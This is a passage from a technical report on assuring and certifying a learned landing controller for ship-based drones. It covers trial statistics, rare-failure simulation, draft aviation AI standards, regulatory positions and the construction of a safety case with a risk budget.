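The same formula works approximately for landings. After 2,995 approaches without a crash, there is a 75% chance that the next 1,000 will be crash-free, and a 50% chance that the next 2,995 will be. The trial's "95% confidence" describes how hard it would be for an unsafe controller to pass, and doesn't give the probability that the next deployment will go well.

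A good record with earlier controllers is only limited evidence that the next one will be safe. If all n products of a development method have succeeded, and the assessor knows nothing else, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that the next will succeed at (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). A training method that had produced five safe controllers in a row would have a 6 in 7 chance (about 86%) of producing a safe sixth.

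The lowest failure rate that testing can show depends on the system and on how much testing its owner can afford, and cheaper computers have lowered it. Engineers often cite this work as proof of a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, but Littlewood and Strigini (2011) reject that reading in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*. With enough simulated tests, the main doubt shifts to the simulator and to the rule that decides whether each test passed. One example of a doubtful rule is the one that counted the simulated rocket's touchdown at 50.7° as a success.

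### Combining trials with earlier evidence

A navy usually has some evidence about a controller before flight trials begin. Its engineers may have simulated the controller, tested it on a rig and verified its runtime safety filter. Bayesian statistics can combine this evidence with the trial results, but the usual method needs a complete probability distribution for the crash rate before the first flight. Nobody can justify such a distribution in detail, and the result depends heavily on the chosen distribution when the trials produce few or no crashes.

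Conservative Bayesian inference asks for much less. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, developed a version for self-driving cars in which the assessor makes one main statement: "I am θ confident that the failure rate is no worse than ε". Many distributions fit this statement, and the method uses the one that gives the lowest final confidence. After n trials without a failure, the confidence that the rate is below a required limit p is at least

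θ(1 − ε)^n ÷ [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

The formula compares two possible controllers, one with a crash rate that just meets the goal ε and one with a crash rate just above the limit p. Each approach without a crash makes it a little less likely that the controller being tested is the second one.

Suppose the goal is one crash in 10,000 approaches and the required limit is one in 1,000. The number of approaches needed for 95% confidence is then:

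| Confidence in the goal before the trials | Approaches needed with no crash |
|---|---|
| 90% | 830 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 10% | 5,710 |
| Classical method, which uses no earlier evidence | 2,995 |

Strong earlier evidence would save over 2,000 approaches, but an assessor who starts out less than about 56% confident that the controller meets the limit would need more flights than under the classical method. Only the Bayesian confidence figure is a probability that the controller meets the limit, and it depends on the assessor's starting belief.

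The savings disappear after a crash. If the best crash rate any drone could achieve is one in a million, because rotors and motors sometimes break, one crash raises the requirement from 830 approaches to about 7,650, more than the 4,742 that the classical method requires. A nearly perfect controller would hardly ever crash, so the crash is strong evidence against the belief that justified the short trial. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) extends the method to assessors who can state their confidence in several ranges of failure rate, and examines how confidence recovers when some tests fail.

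The 90% confidence needs a good justification. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on safety subsystems that contain no machine learning and are simple enough to verify, which in a drone would be the runtime safety filter. But at Kanpur, one failed speed estimate disabled both the policy and the filter, so proving the filter's equations correct would not justify 90% confidence in the whole aircraft. The method also assumes independent trials and an unchanged controller, and it cannot support a claim stronger than the original goal of one in 10,000.

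Zhao and colleagues treat an updated system separately. Their formula can be applied to a landing controller that engineers retrain after it has completed its 830 approaches. If the assessor is 99% confident that the new version is no worse, the new version needs about 240 further approaches without a crash. At 80% confidence, it needs about 2,190, far more than the original did, because the assessor had strong evidence for the old version but has only a moderately strong belief that the new one is no worse.

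### Searching for rare crashes in simulation

Engineers can use simulation to search for crashes too rare to encounter in flight. Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026), in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, distinguish three tasks: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure, which is the only one that gives a crash rate.

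Importance sampling estimates that rate by making dangerous conditions more common in the simulator, then correcting for it. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, give the correction as a weight for each simulated failure:

weight = probability under real conditions ÷ probability in the altered simulator

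Suppose a severe gust strikes just before touchdown on one approach in 1,000, and the controller crashes in a tenth of those cases. Such gusts then cause one crash per 10,000 approaches, so a million ordinary simulations would produce about 100 crashes. If the engineers make the gust occur in half of all simulations, 2,000 runs also produce about 100 crashes. They weight each crash by the gust's real frequency divided by its simulated frequency, which is 0.001 ÷ 0.5, or 0.002. The estimated crash rate is 100 × 0.002 ÷ 2,000, again one in 10,000.

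The method requires a reliable figure for how often the gust occurs. If the true frequency is one approach in 200, the crash rate is five times the estimate, and more simulations would not reveal the error. The altered simulator must also be able to produce every kind of crash that can really happen. The method becomes harder to use as the number of random quantities grows, and a ten-second descent with three wind components updated 20 times a second already has 600.

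Developers of aircraft collision avoidance systems have better data for this purpose. According to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), they modeled how aircraft meet using nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States. For new types of aircraft with too little data, they have to rely on expert judgment. Landing on a ship is closer to the second case, because the wind, deck motion and gust timing all depend on the ship.

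Subset simulation reaches a rare event in stages. For landings, the first stage might find the hardest tenth of all touchdowns, the second the hardest tenth of those, and so on. Five such stages reach a probability of one in 100,000. *SCARCE* (2026) estimates that this takes about 100,000 runs, compared with 10 million for ordinary simulation with an error of around 10%. The method needs a number that shows how close each run came to failure. Contact speed would work for hard landings, but not for crashes where the drone drifts into the hangar.

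Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning to search for failures. It trains a second program, the tester, to control the disturbances, and gives it a higher reward for causing a crash with disturbances that are likely to occur. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to the software of a commercial self-driving truck. As another vehicle cut in front of the truck, the tester added errors to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position.

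In 2,000 ordinary simulations, the truck never collided. By the zero-failure formula, that supports a claim that the collision rate for this scenario is below about one in 670. The trained tester caused collisions in 94.6% of 300 runs. A second method, which trains a generative model to produce a range of dangerous errors, caused nine collisions in 300 runs.

The tester chose the sensor errors on purpose, so the 94.6% is not a crash rate. Its collisions also tended to follow one pattern and to require errors that were much less likely than those in the second method's collisions. In four of the second method's nine collisions, the truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid the crash, and the other five were failures of its planning software. The assumed size of the sensor errors came from a specification, not from measurements of a real sensor. For a landing drone, a tester could choose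 the deck's heave, the gusts and the delay in the speed estimate, and might well find a case in which the Kanpur filter's closing speed is out of date just as the deck begins to rise.

Sitorus and colleagues used a similar method to test a ship's collision avoidance system, with a tester that steered several other ships at once. Once trained, the tester still worked when they replaced the system with another version. A reusable tester would help with learned landing, because engineers could run it against every retrained policy. If it finds no crash, though, it may have searched poorly.

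The truck's planner follows rules, so the result does not show how well these methods work on a learned flight controller. *Temporal Difference Learning of Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Value Functions* tested a learned drone policy, but by repeated ordinary simulation. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, applied importance sampling to learned agents and tested it on more than 300 rare events, some with a probability of one in a billion. They changed the model's weights to make the rare behaviour more common, then corrected for the change. The risk they measured comes from randomness in the agent's choices. A landing policy that always gives the same command for the same readings has no such randomness, so its rare crashes would have to come from the sea, the wind and the sensors.

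Neither Shankar and colleagues nor Angelis and colleagues report a rare-event search on their landing policies. Both groups already have a simulator that can run thousands of flights, so searching for failures would take fairly little extra work. Estimating the crash rate would take much longer, because it requires measuring how often each combination of wind and deck motion occurs on a particular ship.

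## What the draft certification rules ask of a learned flight function

Flight tests cannot demonstrate the very low failure rates that aviation requires, so regulators also examine how engineers developed the software. For conventional software, the usual standard is DO-178C, known in Europe as ED-12C. Machine learning has no equivalent yet. EUROCAE, a European body that writes standards for aviation equipment, is drafting one with the engineering organisation SAE International. The standard, ED-324/ARP6983, is still a draft as of early December 2026, and its first issue will not cover reinforcement learning.

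### Where a trained network breaks the existing rules

Under DO-178C, developers trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and the code back to the requirements. They also record which code their tests have run. If no test reaches a piece of code, either a test is missing or the code serves no requirement.

Neither design traceability nor test coverage works as a check on a neural network. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the drafting committee, explains that a machine produces the detailed design, which does not trace directly to the function's purpose. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test can achieve 100% coverage, because every input passes through the whole network. One sensor reading over a calm deck could therefore complete the coverage record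 without testing the function in rough conditions.

### From operating conditions to the aircraft's computer

The draft leaves the safety assessment of the whole aircraft largely unchanged and adds a layer for the "machine learning constituent", which is one or more trained models and the processing that prepares their inputs and outputs. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the steps, which closely resemble those in guidance from EASA, the European regulator.

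Engineers first specify what the constituent must do and its operational design domain, the conditions in which it must work. For a ship landing, the domain would include the wind over the deck from each direction, the deck's heave, roll and pitch, and the visibility. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) derives the domain from a description of the planned operations and a breakdown of the system's functions. It offers this as one possible method, since EASA sets objectives without specifying the tools or processes for meeting them.

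Next, developers must set quality criteria for the data, document how they collected and prepared them, and divide them into separate sets for training, validation and testing. These requirements are hard to apply to a policy trained by trial and error, which has no fixed dataset because it generates its own practice flights, and these change as it learns. The closest equivalents are the simulator, the records of deck motion and the reward, so an assessor would have to examine all three. For example, good weather data would not have corrected the reward that gave a simulated rocket credit for touching down at 50.7°. Shankar and colleagues held out one heave record for both validation and testing, and an assessor would probably want a different record for the final test.

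Engineers then train the model and verify that it meets its requirements on data not used in training. EASA's guidance also calls for a numerical bound on the model's performance on new inputs, and for evidence that small disturbances or noise will not disrupt it. Engineers can test an object-recognition network on individual pictures with known answers, but they have to test a landing policy over whole descents because each command affects the next sensor reading.

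Finally, engineers move the model from the training computers to the aircraft, which has much less computing power. They may have to rewrite the model in another programming language or round its weights to save memory, and either change can slightly alter its commands. The ordinary standards still apply to the hardware and to the code that runs the model. But checking them separately cannot show that the installed model behaves like the trained one, so the team must compare the two after integration. On a drone, this comparison should include timing, since a correct command that arrives late can still cause a hard landing.

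### What the first issue leaves out

The committee's presentation, based on the seventh draft, lists crewed and uncrewed aircraft in the scope of Issue 1. It then sets three limits on the machine learning:

- The model must not adapt in service, which rules out learning in flight.
- Developers must have trained it by supervised learning, in which each training example comes with the correct answer.
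- Its development assurance level must be no higher than C.

Most landing policies would meet the first condition, because their weights stay fixed after training. The Kanpur policy's memory of recent readings does not change its weights, so it does not count as learning in flight.

The second condition excludes the Kanpur policy and every other landing policy trained by reinforcement learning. Issue 1 could still cover some supporting networks, such as the forecasting network of Li and colleagues at Shanghai University, which was trained on recordings by supervised learning. It could not cover the policy that uses the forecast.

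A developer might try to get round this condition by using supervised learning to train a second network to copy the commands of a finished landing policy. The copy would meet the wording of the condition, but the draft also requires good data, and the "correct answers" in its training data would be the first policy's decisions. Someone would still have to show that those decisions were safe.

The third condition depends on how much harm a failure could do. Assurance levels run from A, for failures that could be catastrophic, down to E, for failures with no effect on safety. In the civil scheme for crewed aircraft, a failure that could kill a few people normally calls for level B, so a policy that could drive a turning rotor into the deck crew would probably be above the limit. Keeping everyone clear of the deck might lower the required level to C. A runtime safety filter might also help,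 but only if it were independent of the policy, unlike the one at Kanpur.

The publication date of ED-324 has slipped several times and may well slip again. In mid-2025, EUROCAE was aiming for the end of that year. By August 2025, the committee had moved the target to June 2026. It was still working through about 1,800 comments from a ballot of SAE members, and EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) had just invited the public to send more. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), published in June 2026, still listed the standard as under development. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, now gives a target of 31 December 2026 and lists a meeting on 7 December.

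The standard will take longer to cover reinforcement learning. The committee plans to include it in Issue 2, for which the working group's page lists no date. The page does list a gap analysis paper on reinforcement learning, due on 30 June 2027, but this will only identify what the standard lacks, and the missing parts will still need to be written.

### The European and American regulators

EASA published its first proposed rules on AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. The proposal sets out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, it covers supervised and unsupervised learning, and EASA will add reinforcement learning later. The comment period closed in March 2026. As of September, EASA had not published its responses or a second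 proposal, which will apply the general framework to each area of aviation (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*).

The proposal also covers only systems that assist people or work with them, which EASA calls Levels 1 and 2. In a conference paper from September, EASA (2026) says Level 2 systems act automatically under human oversight, while Level 3 systems operate with little or no real-time human intervention. It warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests that regulators ask whether the human's role is realistic in abnormal conditions. By that test, the last few metres of a ship landing belong at Level 3 even if a remote operator is watching, because the operator could seldom react in time to prevent a collision so close to the hangar.

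On 3 June 2026, EASA released a third issue of its concept paper on AI, which adds the two missing subjects, reinforcement learning and Level 3 automation. It took comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026). The concept paper gives developers an idea of the evidence EASA expects, but it is proposed guidance, not law.

The FAA has no general rule for machine learning. It agrees with the committee about the problem, and its *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning says that safety "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance". The FAA decides what evidence is needed case by case, in a document called an issue paper, and plans to write broader standards later. On 28 September 2026, its *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* page listed no drafts on any subject.

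The best-documented case is a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude to pilots. Collins and the FAA chose it because a failure would do little harm. The network is at level D, and the pilot can ignore its advice. Collins described the network, its operating conditions, its training data and process, and its test results, and the FAA agreed on how this evidence could meet the existing requirements. Cofer, one of the three people who describe the project, works for Collins, but the approved issue paper is on record. It shows that a neural network can pass through the existing process, though it is much weaker evidence about a network that flies the aircraft.

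The FAA also has reservations about ED-324. It believes the draft concentrates too much on how developers build a model and too little on the finished model. It wants measurements of the trained model, including its expected error, its sensitivity to small input changes, and its precision, meaning how closely its output matches the expected output in the data.

For reinforcement learning, the FAA has the stronger argument. Policies trained by the same procedure can vary with the random seed, so a well-documented process provides little evidence about the policy on board. But the FAA's list does not fully fit a landing policy. Measuring precision requires a correct answer for every input, and nobody can give the correct thrust for a drone 2 metres above a heaving deck. A landing policy would instead need measures of outcome, such as contact speed and distance from the landing spot.

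### A naval drone needs military approval

None of these civil proposals would directly govern a drone flying from a warship. European civil aviation law exempts aircraft on military operations, and the AI Act exempts AI used only for defence. Military authorities approve their own aircraft. In the United States, the Naval Air Systems Command clears Navy aircraft for flight. Civil standards still matter because military authorities often accept compliance with them as evidence of airworthiness.

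Britain's Military Aviation Authority requires an air system safety case under Regulatory Article 1205, with lighter arrangements for low-risk drones. The safety case must cover the aircraft as its crews will use it, including the equipment and people it depends on, and must be kept up to date throughout the aircraft's service. A named senior officer, the duty holder, is personally responsible for the risk to life. That risk must be tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable, which means that the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

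The article applies to air systems in general and provides no method for verifying a trained network. The Ministry of Defence's 2024 directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, covers AI across defence and is not an airworthiness standard for flight controls. A British team could therefore put forward a control policy trained by reinforcement learning without being subject to the limits in ED-324. But nobody has told the team or the duty holder how much evidence is enough, so two duty holders could look at the same 51 landings and reach different decisions.

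### Waiting for a standard or approving limited uses now

A shared standard would make such decisions more consistent. It would also save money, since Bezzecchi and colleagues expect that companies will have to certify the same system twice unless Europe and the United States agree. The strongest reason to wait for one is that each developer would otherwise help choose the tests for its own product. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports a further objection from the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots and considers "black box" systems unsuitable.

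Supporters of limited approvals reply that regulators cannot write good rules for technology they have never handled. One panellist quoted in Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future* says that the FAA "wants the industry to help teach the regulator". Another argues that engineers should verify a function by its behaviour and its effect on safety, whether it uses a neural network or conventional software. The Aerospace Industries Association's *Policy Principles for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Within Aviation* favours using existing rules and adding new ones only where necessary. These views come mostly from companies that want to sell the technology, but the Collins project gives them some support. EASA is already handling early applications through special conditions for individual projects, although it initially accepts only supervised learning below level B.

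The second argument is weaker for a landing policy than for cruising altitudes. It depends on engineers observing enough of the behaviour, but a dangerous combination of wave and gust may never occur during a trial. A pilot can also ignore a poor altitude suggestion, but if a learned controller makes a mistake a metre above the deck, there may be no time for anyone to act.

A navy could start with something closer to the Collins function. A network trained on recorded deck motion could advise the remote operator when to begin a descent, while a conventional controller flew the aircraft. Bad advice could still cause a hard landing, so the assurance level might well be higher than D.

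Approval for a learned controller to fly the landing itself would need tighter limits. The navy could restrict it to gentle seas within reach of an airfield, with the deck clear of people and the hangar closed. These precautions limit the harm from a bad decision even if nobody can explain why the network made it. Waiting for Issue 1 of ED-324 would not make approval much easier, because the controller would still be outside its scope. The navy can already use the useful parts of the draft by defining the operating conditions before training, keeping separate data for the final test, and comparing the installed network with the trained one.

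## Building a safety case for a learned deck recovery

No standard yet specifies what a learned landing controller must achieve, so a navy's engineers have to derive their own targets from the harm they want to prevent. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, shows how to do this for a simpler function, a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft nears a "No Entry" sign. Pai starts with a safety objective for the aircraft and derives from it the share of camera images in which a neural network is allowed to miss the sign.

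### From an aircraft's target to a network's target

The derivation has five steps:

1. Safety engineers judge how much harm a faulty alert could do. The pilot is also looking out for signs, so they class the effect as minor, for which aviation guidance allows one failure in 1,000 flight hours.
2. A fault tree, a diagram of how small failures combine into a larger one, divides this allowance among the parts of the system. The detector may miss a sign in at most 2 of 10,000 taxi operations.
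3. The detector examines 12 images and confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least six. It therefore fails if the network misses the sign in seven or more.
4. If the network misses the sign in each image with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of seven or more misses is the sum of C(12, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(12−i) for i from 7 to 12. Here C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. The sum reaches 2 in 10,000 when p is 12.4%, and Pai sets the requirement at 10% to leave a margin.
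5. The number of test images follows from n ≥ ln(2 ÷ δ) ÷ 2ε². Pai sets ε, the tolerated error in the measured miss rate, at 0.012, and δ, the chance of a larger error, at 0.001. The result is 26,393 independent images.

A network that misses one image in ten can thus support a detector that misses about one sign in 20,000. This works only if the misses are independent, but successive images of the same sign are nearly identical, so dirt on the sign could make the network miss it in all 12. If the network always either detected the sign in all 12 images or missed it in all 12, the detector would miss one sign in ten, 500 times the allowed rate.

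Pai accepts that the images are not independent, but argues that the calculation only sets the requirements, which engineers must then check on realistic image sequences. That is fair, but it means the 10% target offers little reassurance by itself. The important test is whether the whole detector meets the limit of 2 in 10,000. Pai also assumes that the camera works, nothing else in view resembles the sign, and the mix of conditions does not change over time. The derivation leaves out false alarms, which Pai says makes the requirements too optimistic.

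A landing team could follow the same steps down to the controller. The controller's targets, such as how often the policy needs the safety filter, would have to describe whole approaches rather than single commands.

### The University of York's method

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a method for building the part of a safety case that covers a learned component. Its six stages are defining the component's safety role, writing requirements for the model, managing the data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage produces part of the safety argument, and if a stage fails, the team may have to return to an earlier one.

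AMLAS takes the system's safety requirements as given, including the acceptable level of risk. It lets the team set less demanding requirements for the learned component if a conventional backup does part of the work, as a runtime safety filter does in a landing. AMLAS focuses mainly on supervised learning, so *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts it for controllers trained by trial and error.

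The main change is in the data stage, where the team produces a training plan, an internal test plan and a verification plan instead of datasets. A separate team writes the verification plan, and the developers cannot see it while they build the controller. Imrie and colleagues demonstrated this with a simulated delivery vehicle that had to reach its goal before its energy ran out.

| Requirement | Developers' tests (1,000 runs) | Verifiers' random tests (500 runs) | Verifiers' tests starting near the obstacle (250 runs) |
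|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in at least 60% of runs | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Spends at most 20 time steps in unsafe zones | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 |
| Hits the obstacle in at most 10% of runs | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The vehicle met all three requirements in the random tests but missed two when it started close to the obstacle. For a landing controller, an equivalent test would start each descent just before the deck begins to rise.

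Two of the passing results are weaker than they look. With 1,000 runs, a measured success rate of 60.2% is compatible with a true rate of about 57%. The time in unsafe zones is an average, but the requirement applies to every mission, and some runs may have spent well over 20 steps there. A safety case for deck landing that relied on average contact speed would have the same flaw.

*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) criticises AMLAS for concentrating on development and relying on manual work. The first criticism matters more at sea, where much of the risk depends on how a crew uses the drone after development ends.

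### How the argument fits together

AMLAS records its arguments in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which draws a safety case as a tree. The top goal is the main claim. A strategy explains how the team will support it, sub-goals break it into smaller claims, and each branch ends in evidence. Other boxes define terms and state assumptions. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses Claims–Arguments–Evidence, a notation with the same basic structure but different names for the parts.

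Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, works through the example of an insulin pump. The top claim is that the pump is "adequately safe" for "routine use", and separate notes define both terms. The hazard log lists low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection, so the strategy is to show that the team has controlled each one. The team then learns from experience with earlier pumps that the materials can cause allergic reactions, and has to add a branch to the argument for this fourth hazard.

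The pump's original argument failed because its list of hazards was incomplete, even if every claim in the argument was true. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) address this in *Assurance 2.0* by asking for deductive steps, in which the main claim must be true if all the claims below it are. A step that covers a list of hazards then needs a further claim, with its own evidence, that the list is complete.

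### An invented drone and ship

Consider an invented 20 kg multirotor drone that lands on an invented 90-metre patrol ship. A learned policy flies the descent through a conventional autopilot, and a runtime safety filter can abort it. The top claim might be:

*Recovering this drone to this ship poses an acceptable risk to the crew, the ship and the aircraft when the wind over the deck is at most 20 knots and within 30° of the bow, roll is at most 4°, pitch is at most 2°, and the landing spot rises or falls at no more than 0.6 metres per second.*

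The safety case must define "acceptable" separately for the crew, the ship and the aircraft. For the crew, it could mean that nobody is on the open deck until the rotors stop, and that the duty holder has accepted the remaining risk. For the ship, it could mean at most one deck strike in 100,000 approaches, where a deck strike is any contact with the ship outside the landing gear's limits. For the aircraft, it could mean losing at most one drone in 1,000 recoveries, including drones that ditch because they run out of energy.

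Seven branches support the claim.

| Branch | What the team claims | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards identified | The hazard list covers every credible way to hurt someone or damage the ship or drone | A hazard log from first approach to lashing down, checked by deck crew and against past accidents |
| Policy adequate | Within the limits, the policy lands gently and rarely needs the filter | Simulations graded by wind and deck motion, then rig and sea trials of the installed version |
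| Filter effective | Given good readings, the filter stops almost every dangerous descent | Proof of its rule, and trials with deliberately bad commands |
| Sensing valid | The system detects late, frozen or wrong readings in time to act | Injected faults, and tests in spray, glare and darkness against a separate measurement |
| Aborts survivable | The drone can climb clear from any height at which it may abort | Aborts from each height in the strongest permitted wind from each direction |
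| Limits enforced | The drone does not start or continue an approach outside its limits | Wind and deck-motion records for every approach, and tests of an automatic lockout |
| Changes controlled | Nobody flies a changed system before repeating the affected tests | Version records and the results of repeated tests |

Singletary and colleagues had a test pilot try to defeat an F-16's limits in flight, and those flights are a good model for testing the filter. A drone team could replace the policy with a program that deliberately dives at the deck.

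Several branches also need monitoring in flight. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) describe three kinds of monitor in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*. The first checks the operating conditions, the second rejects inputs unlike the training data, and the third looks for abnormal behaviour in the model itself. They tested the approach on a network that finds runways during landing. On the invented ship, the first kind would use an anemometer and a deck-motion sensor. The second could catch a camera image full of spray, and the third could catch a policy whose commands begin to swing rapidly.

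### A risk budget

A risk budget divides the permitted deck strikes among their causes. Call an approach a demand if the drone would have struck the deck without the filter. Suppose that demands occur once in 50 approaches and that the filter fails on one demand in 1,000. If the two failures are independent, the deck-strike rate is

1/50 × 1/1,000 = 1/50,000

This is twice the target of one in 100,000. Halving the demand rate would be enough to meet it.

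The real rate could be far worse, because the same bad estimate can mislead the policy and blind the filter. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Let d be the demand rate, f the filter's failure rate when its readings are good, and b the share of demands caused by an estimate that also disables the filter. Then

deck-strike rate = d × [b + (1 − b) × f]

| Demand rate (d) | Filter failure rate (f) | Share with a common cause (b) | Deck strikes |
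|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 1 in 1,000 | none | 1 in 50,000 |
| 1 in 50 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 | about 1 in 500 |
| 1 in 50 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 | about 1 in 500 |
| 1 in 50 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 25,000 |

If one demand in ten comes from a fault that also defeats the filter, deck strikes become about 100 times as frequent. Making the filter ten times as reliable then has almost no effect, so the team should focus on separating the sensors. The one-in-ten figure is invented, but such a fault did occur in one of the Kanpur landings, when a speed estimate stuck at zero caused errors in both the policy and the filter.

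Formal guarantees can easily leave this problem out. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (2025), a survey of the assumptions behind formal guarantees, found that assumptions about perception accompany safety guarantees less often than they accompany guarantees of performance or feasibility. A proof that the filter always stops in time may therefore depend on an unstated assumption that the readings are accurate.

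*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) calls for an analysis of whether a learned sensor and the guard that checks it rely on similar input data. It also describes keeping machine learning out of the guard as reasonable. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, show that a safety monitor can use the output of learned components and keep its formal guarantee if certain conditions hold. This could reduce needless aborts, but a landing team would have to show that those conditions hold on a wet deck at night.

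Some deck strikes have nothing to do with the filter missing a bad descent. An abort can itself end in a collision, and a motor can fail over the deck. A fuller budget, again with invented figures, might look like this:

| Cause | Assumption | Deck strikes per million approaches |
|---|---|---|
| The policy errs and the filter fails | 1 in 500 approaches × 1 in 1,000 demands | 2 |
| One bad estimate defeats both | 1 in 500,000 approaches | 2 |
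| An abort ends in a collision | 1 in 20 approaches × 1 in 20,000 aborts | 2.5 |
| A motor, rotor or autopilot fails over the deck | 1 in 400,000 approaches | 2.5 |
| Reserve for causes not yet known | | 1 |
| **Total** | | **10** |

The target of one strike in 100,000 approaches is equal to ten per million. The abort line shows that needless aborts also add strikes. At Kanpur, the filter aborted 30 of 81 approaches. If the invented drone aborted as often, aborts alone would cause about 18 strikes per million approaches, nearly twice the budget.

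Two separate sensors could meet the second line. If each independently gives a dangerous reading on one approach in 1,000, both do so on one in a million. But if spray blinds both on one approach in 10,000, spray alone would cause 100 strikes per million approaches, ten times the whole target. Spray would be less likely to blind both sensors if they were a camera and a radar altimeter rather than two cameras.

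Dividing the target also makes testing more manageable. About 1,500 approaches without a demand would support the one-in-500 figure with 95% confidence, and about 3,000 staged demands without a failure would support the filter's figure at the same confidence. Testing the overall target directly would take about 300,000 approaches without a strike. The smaller tests can replace the larger one only if the team has separate evidence about common causes, because the multiplication in the first line ignores them.

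### The strongest doubts and the answers to them

In safety engineering, a defeater is a reason to doubt part of the argument. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish rebutting defeaters, which are evidence that a claim is false, from undercutting defeaters, which show that the evidence does not support the claim. A deck strike in calm weather would rebut a claim that the policy is safe. A discovery that every trial took place in calm weather would undercut a claim about rough seas.

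*A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) sorts defeaters into seven broad categories, which a team could use as prompts when looking for defeaters in its own safety case. The taxonomy draws on only six safety arguments, some of them for small drones, so it cannot be complete.

#### Weather the policy has never met

*Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example claim that a small drone can fly safely in the current wind, with the defeater "unless unexpected wind shear or turbulence occurs at higher altitudes". Behind a ship's hangar, shear and turbulence also occur at low altitude, and a wind sensor on the mast may not register them.

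The best available approach is to keep the operating limits well inside the tested conditions and to abort when the drone's readings are unlike its training data. A drone developer consulted for *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Safety and Trustworthiness in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Dearstyne, Alarcon Granadeno et al., 2025) proposed checking for this with the Mahalanobis distance. It measures how far a set of readings lies from the training average, allowing for how much each reading normally varies and how the readings vary together. This could flag an extreme tilt or an odd combination of tilt and speed, but it could miss a dangerous gust if each set of readings looked normal and only their order was new.

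#### Sensors shared by the policy and the filter

The filter should have its own sensor and processing, and the team should test whether one fault can disable both the filter and the learned controller. The team could freeze a reading, delay it by half a second or spray salt water over both sensors, and record what the filter does. These tests provide evidence for b, the figure with the largest effect on the risk budget. They cover only the faults the team thought to try, so the team should also check flight records for moments when the two sensors' readings differed from the ship's own measurements.

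#### Retraining that voids earlier evidence

Bloomfield and Rushby ask how likely a piece of evidence would be if the claim were true, and how likely if it were false. One measure of its strength is

[P(e | c) − P(e | not c)] ÷ [P(e | c) + P(e | not c)]

where e is the evidence and c the claim. A result near 1 is strong support, and 0 is none. Suppose that a policy completes 1,500 approaches without a demand. This has a 74% chance of happening if its true demand rate is 1 in 5,000, and a 0.2% chance if it is 1 in 250, so the measure is about 0.99. Now suppose that the engineers retrain the policy. The old policy's record would be the same whether the new one was safe or not, so for the new policy the measure is 0.

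Giving a new version no credit for evidence from the old one is too harsh if the team has good reason to believe that the new version is no worse, but that belief needs its own evidence. Lee and colleagues note that ordinary safety cases assume a fixed configuration, whereas an outside supplier can change an AI model outside the system owner's control. A navy should therefore refuse automatic updates and check before each flight that the installed weights are the approved ones.

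Each type of change requires repeating a different set of tests. New weights would require new simulations, new approach trials and a new measurement of the demand rate, but the airwake measurements and the filter's proof would remain valid. A new camera would require reassessing the policy, filter and sensing branches of the safety case. A new structure near the hangar would not affect the software, but it would change the airwake, which would require new wind limits and new evidence on aborts. Moving the drone to another ship would require reassessing almost the entire case.

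#### Crews who fly outside the limits

The pressure to break the limits is greatest when the weather worsens while the drone is in the air, with little energy left and no other deck in range. Software could block an approach when the ship's sensors show conditions outside the limits, but the drone would then have to ditch. The safety case needs to specify whether the captain may override the software, and under what conditions, such as an empty deck and a closed hangar, so that nobody has to decide in a hurry.

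Hawkins answers a similar doubt about the insulin pump with user training and independent audits. An audit of the ship's records would show how often crews overrode the lockout and whether overrides were becoming routine.

### A staged release

The team can release the drone in stages, starting where a mistake would do the least harm. The figures below are invented, like those in the risk budget.

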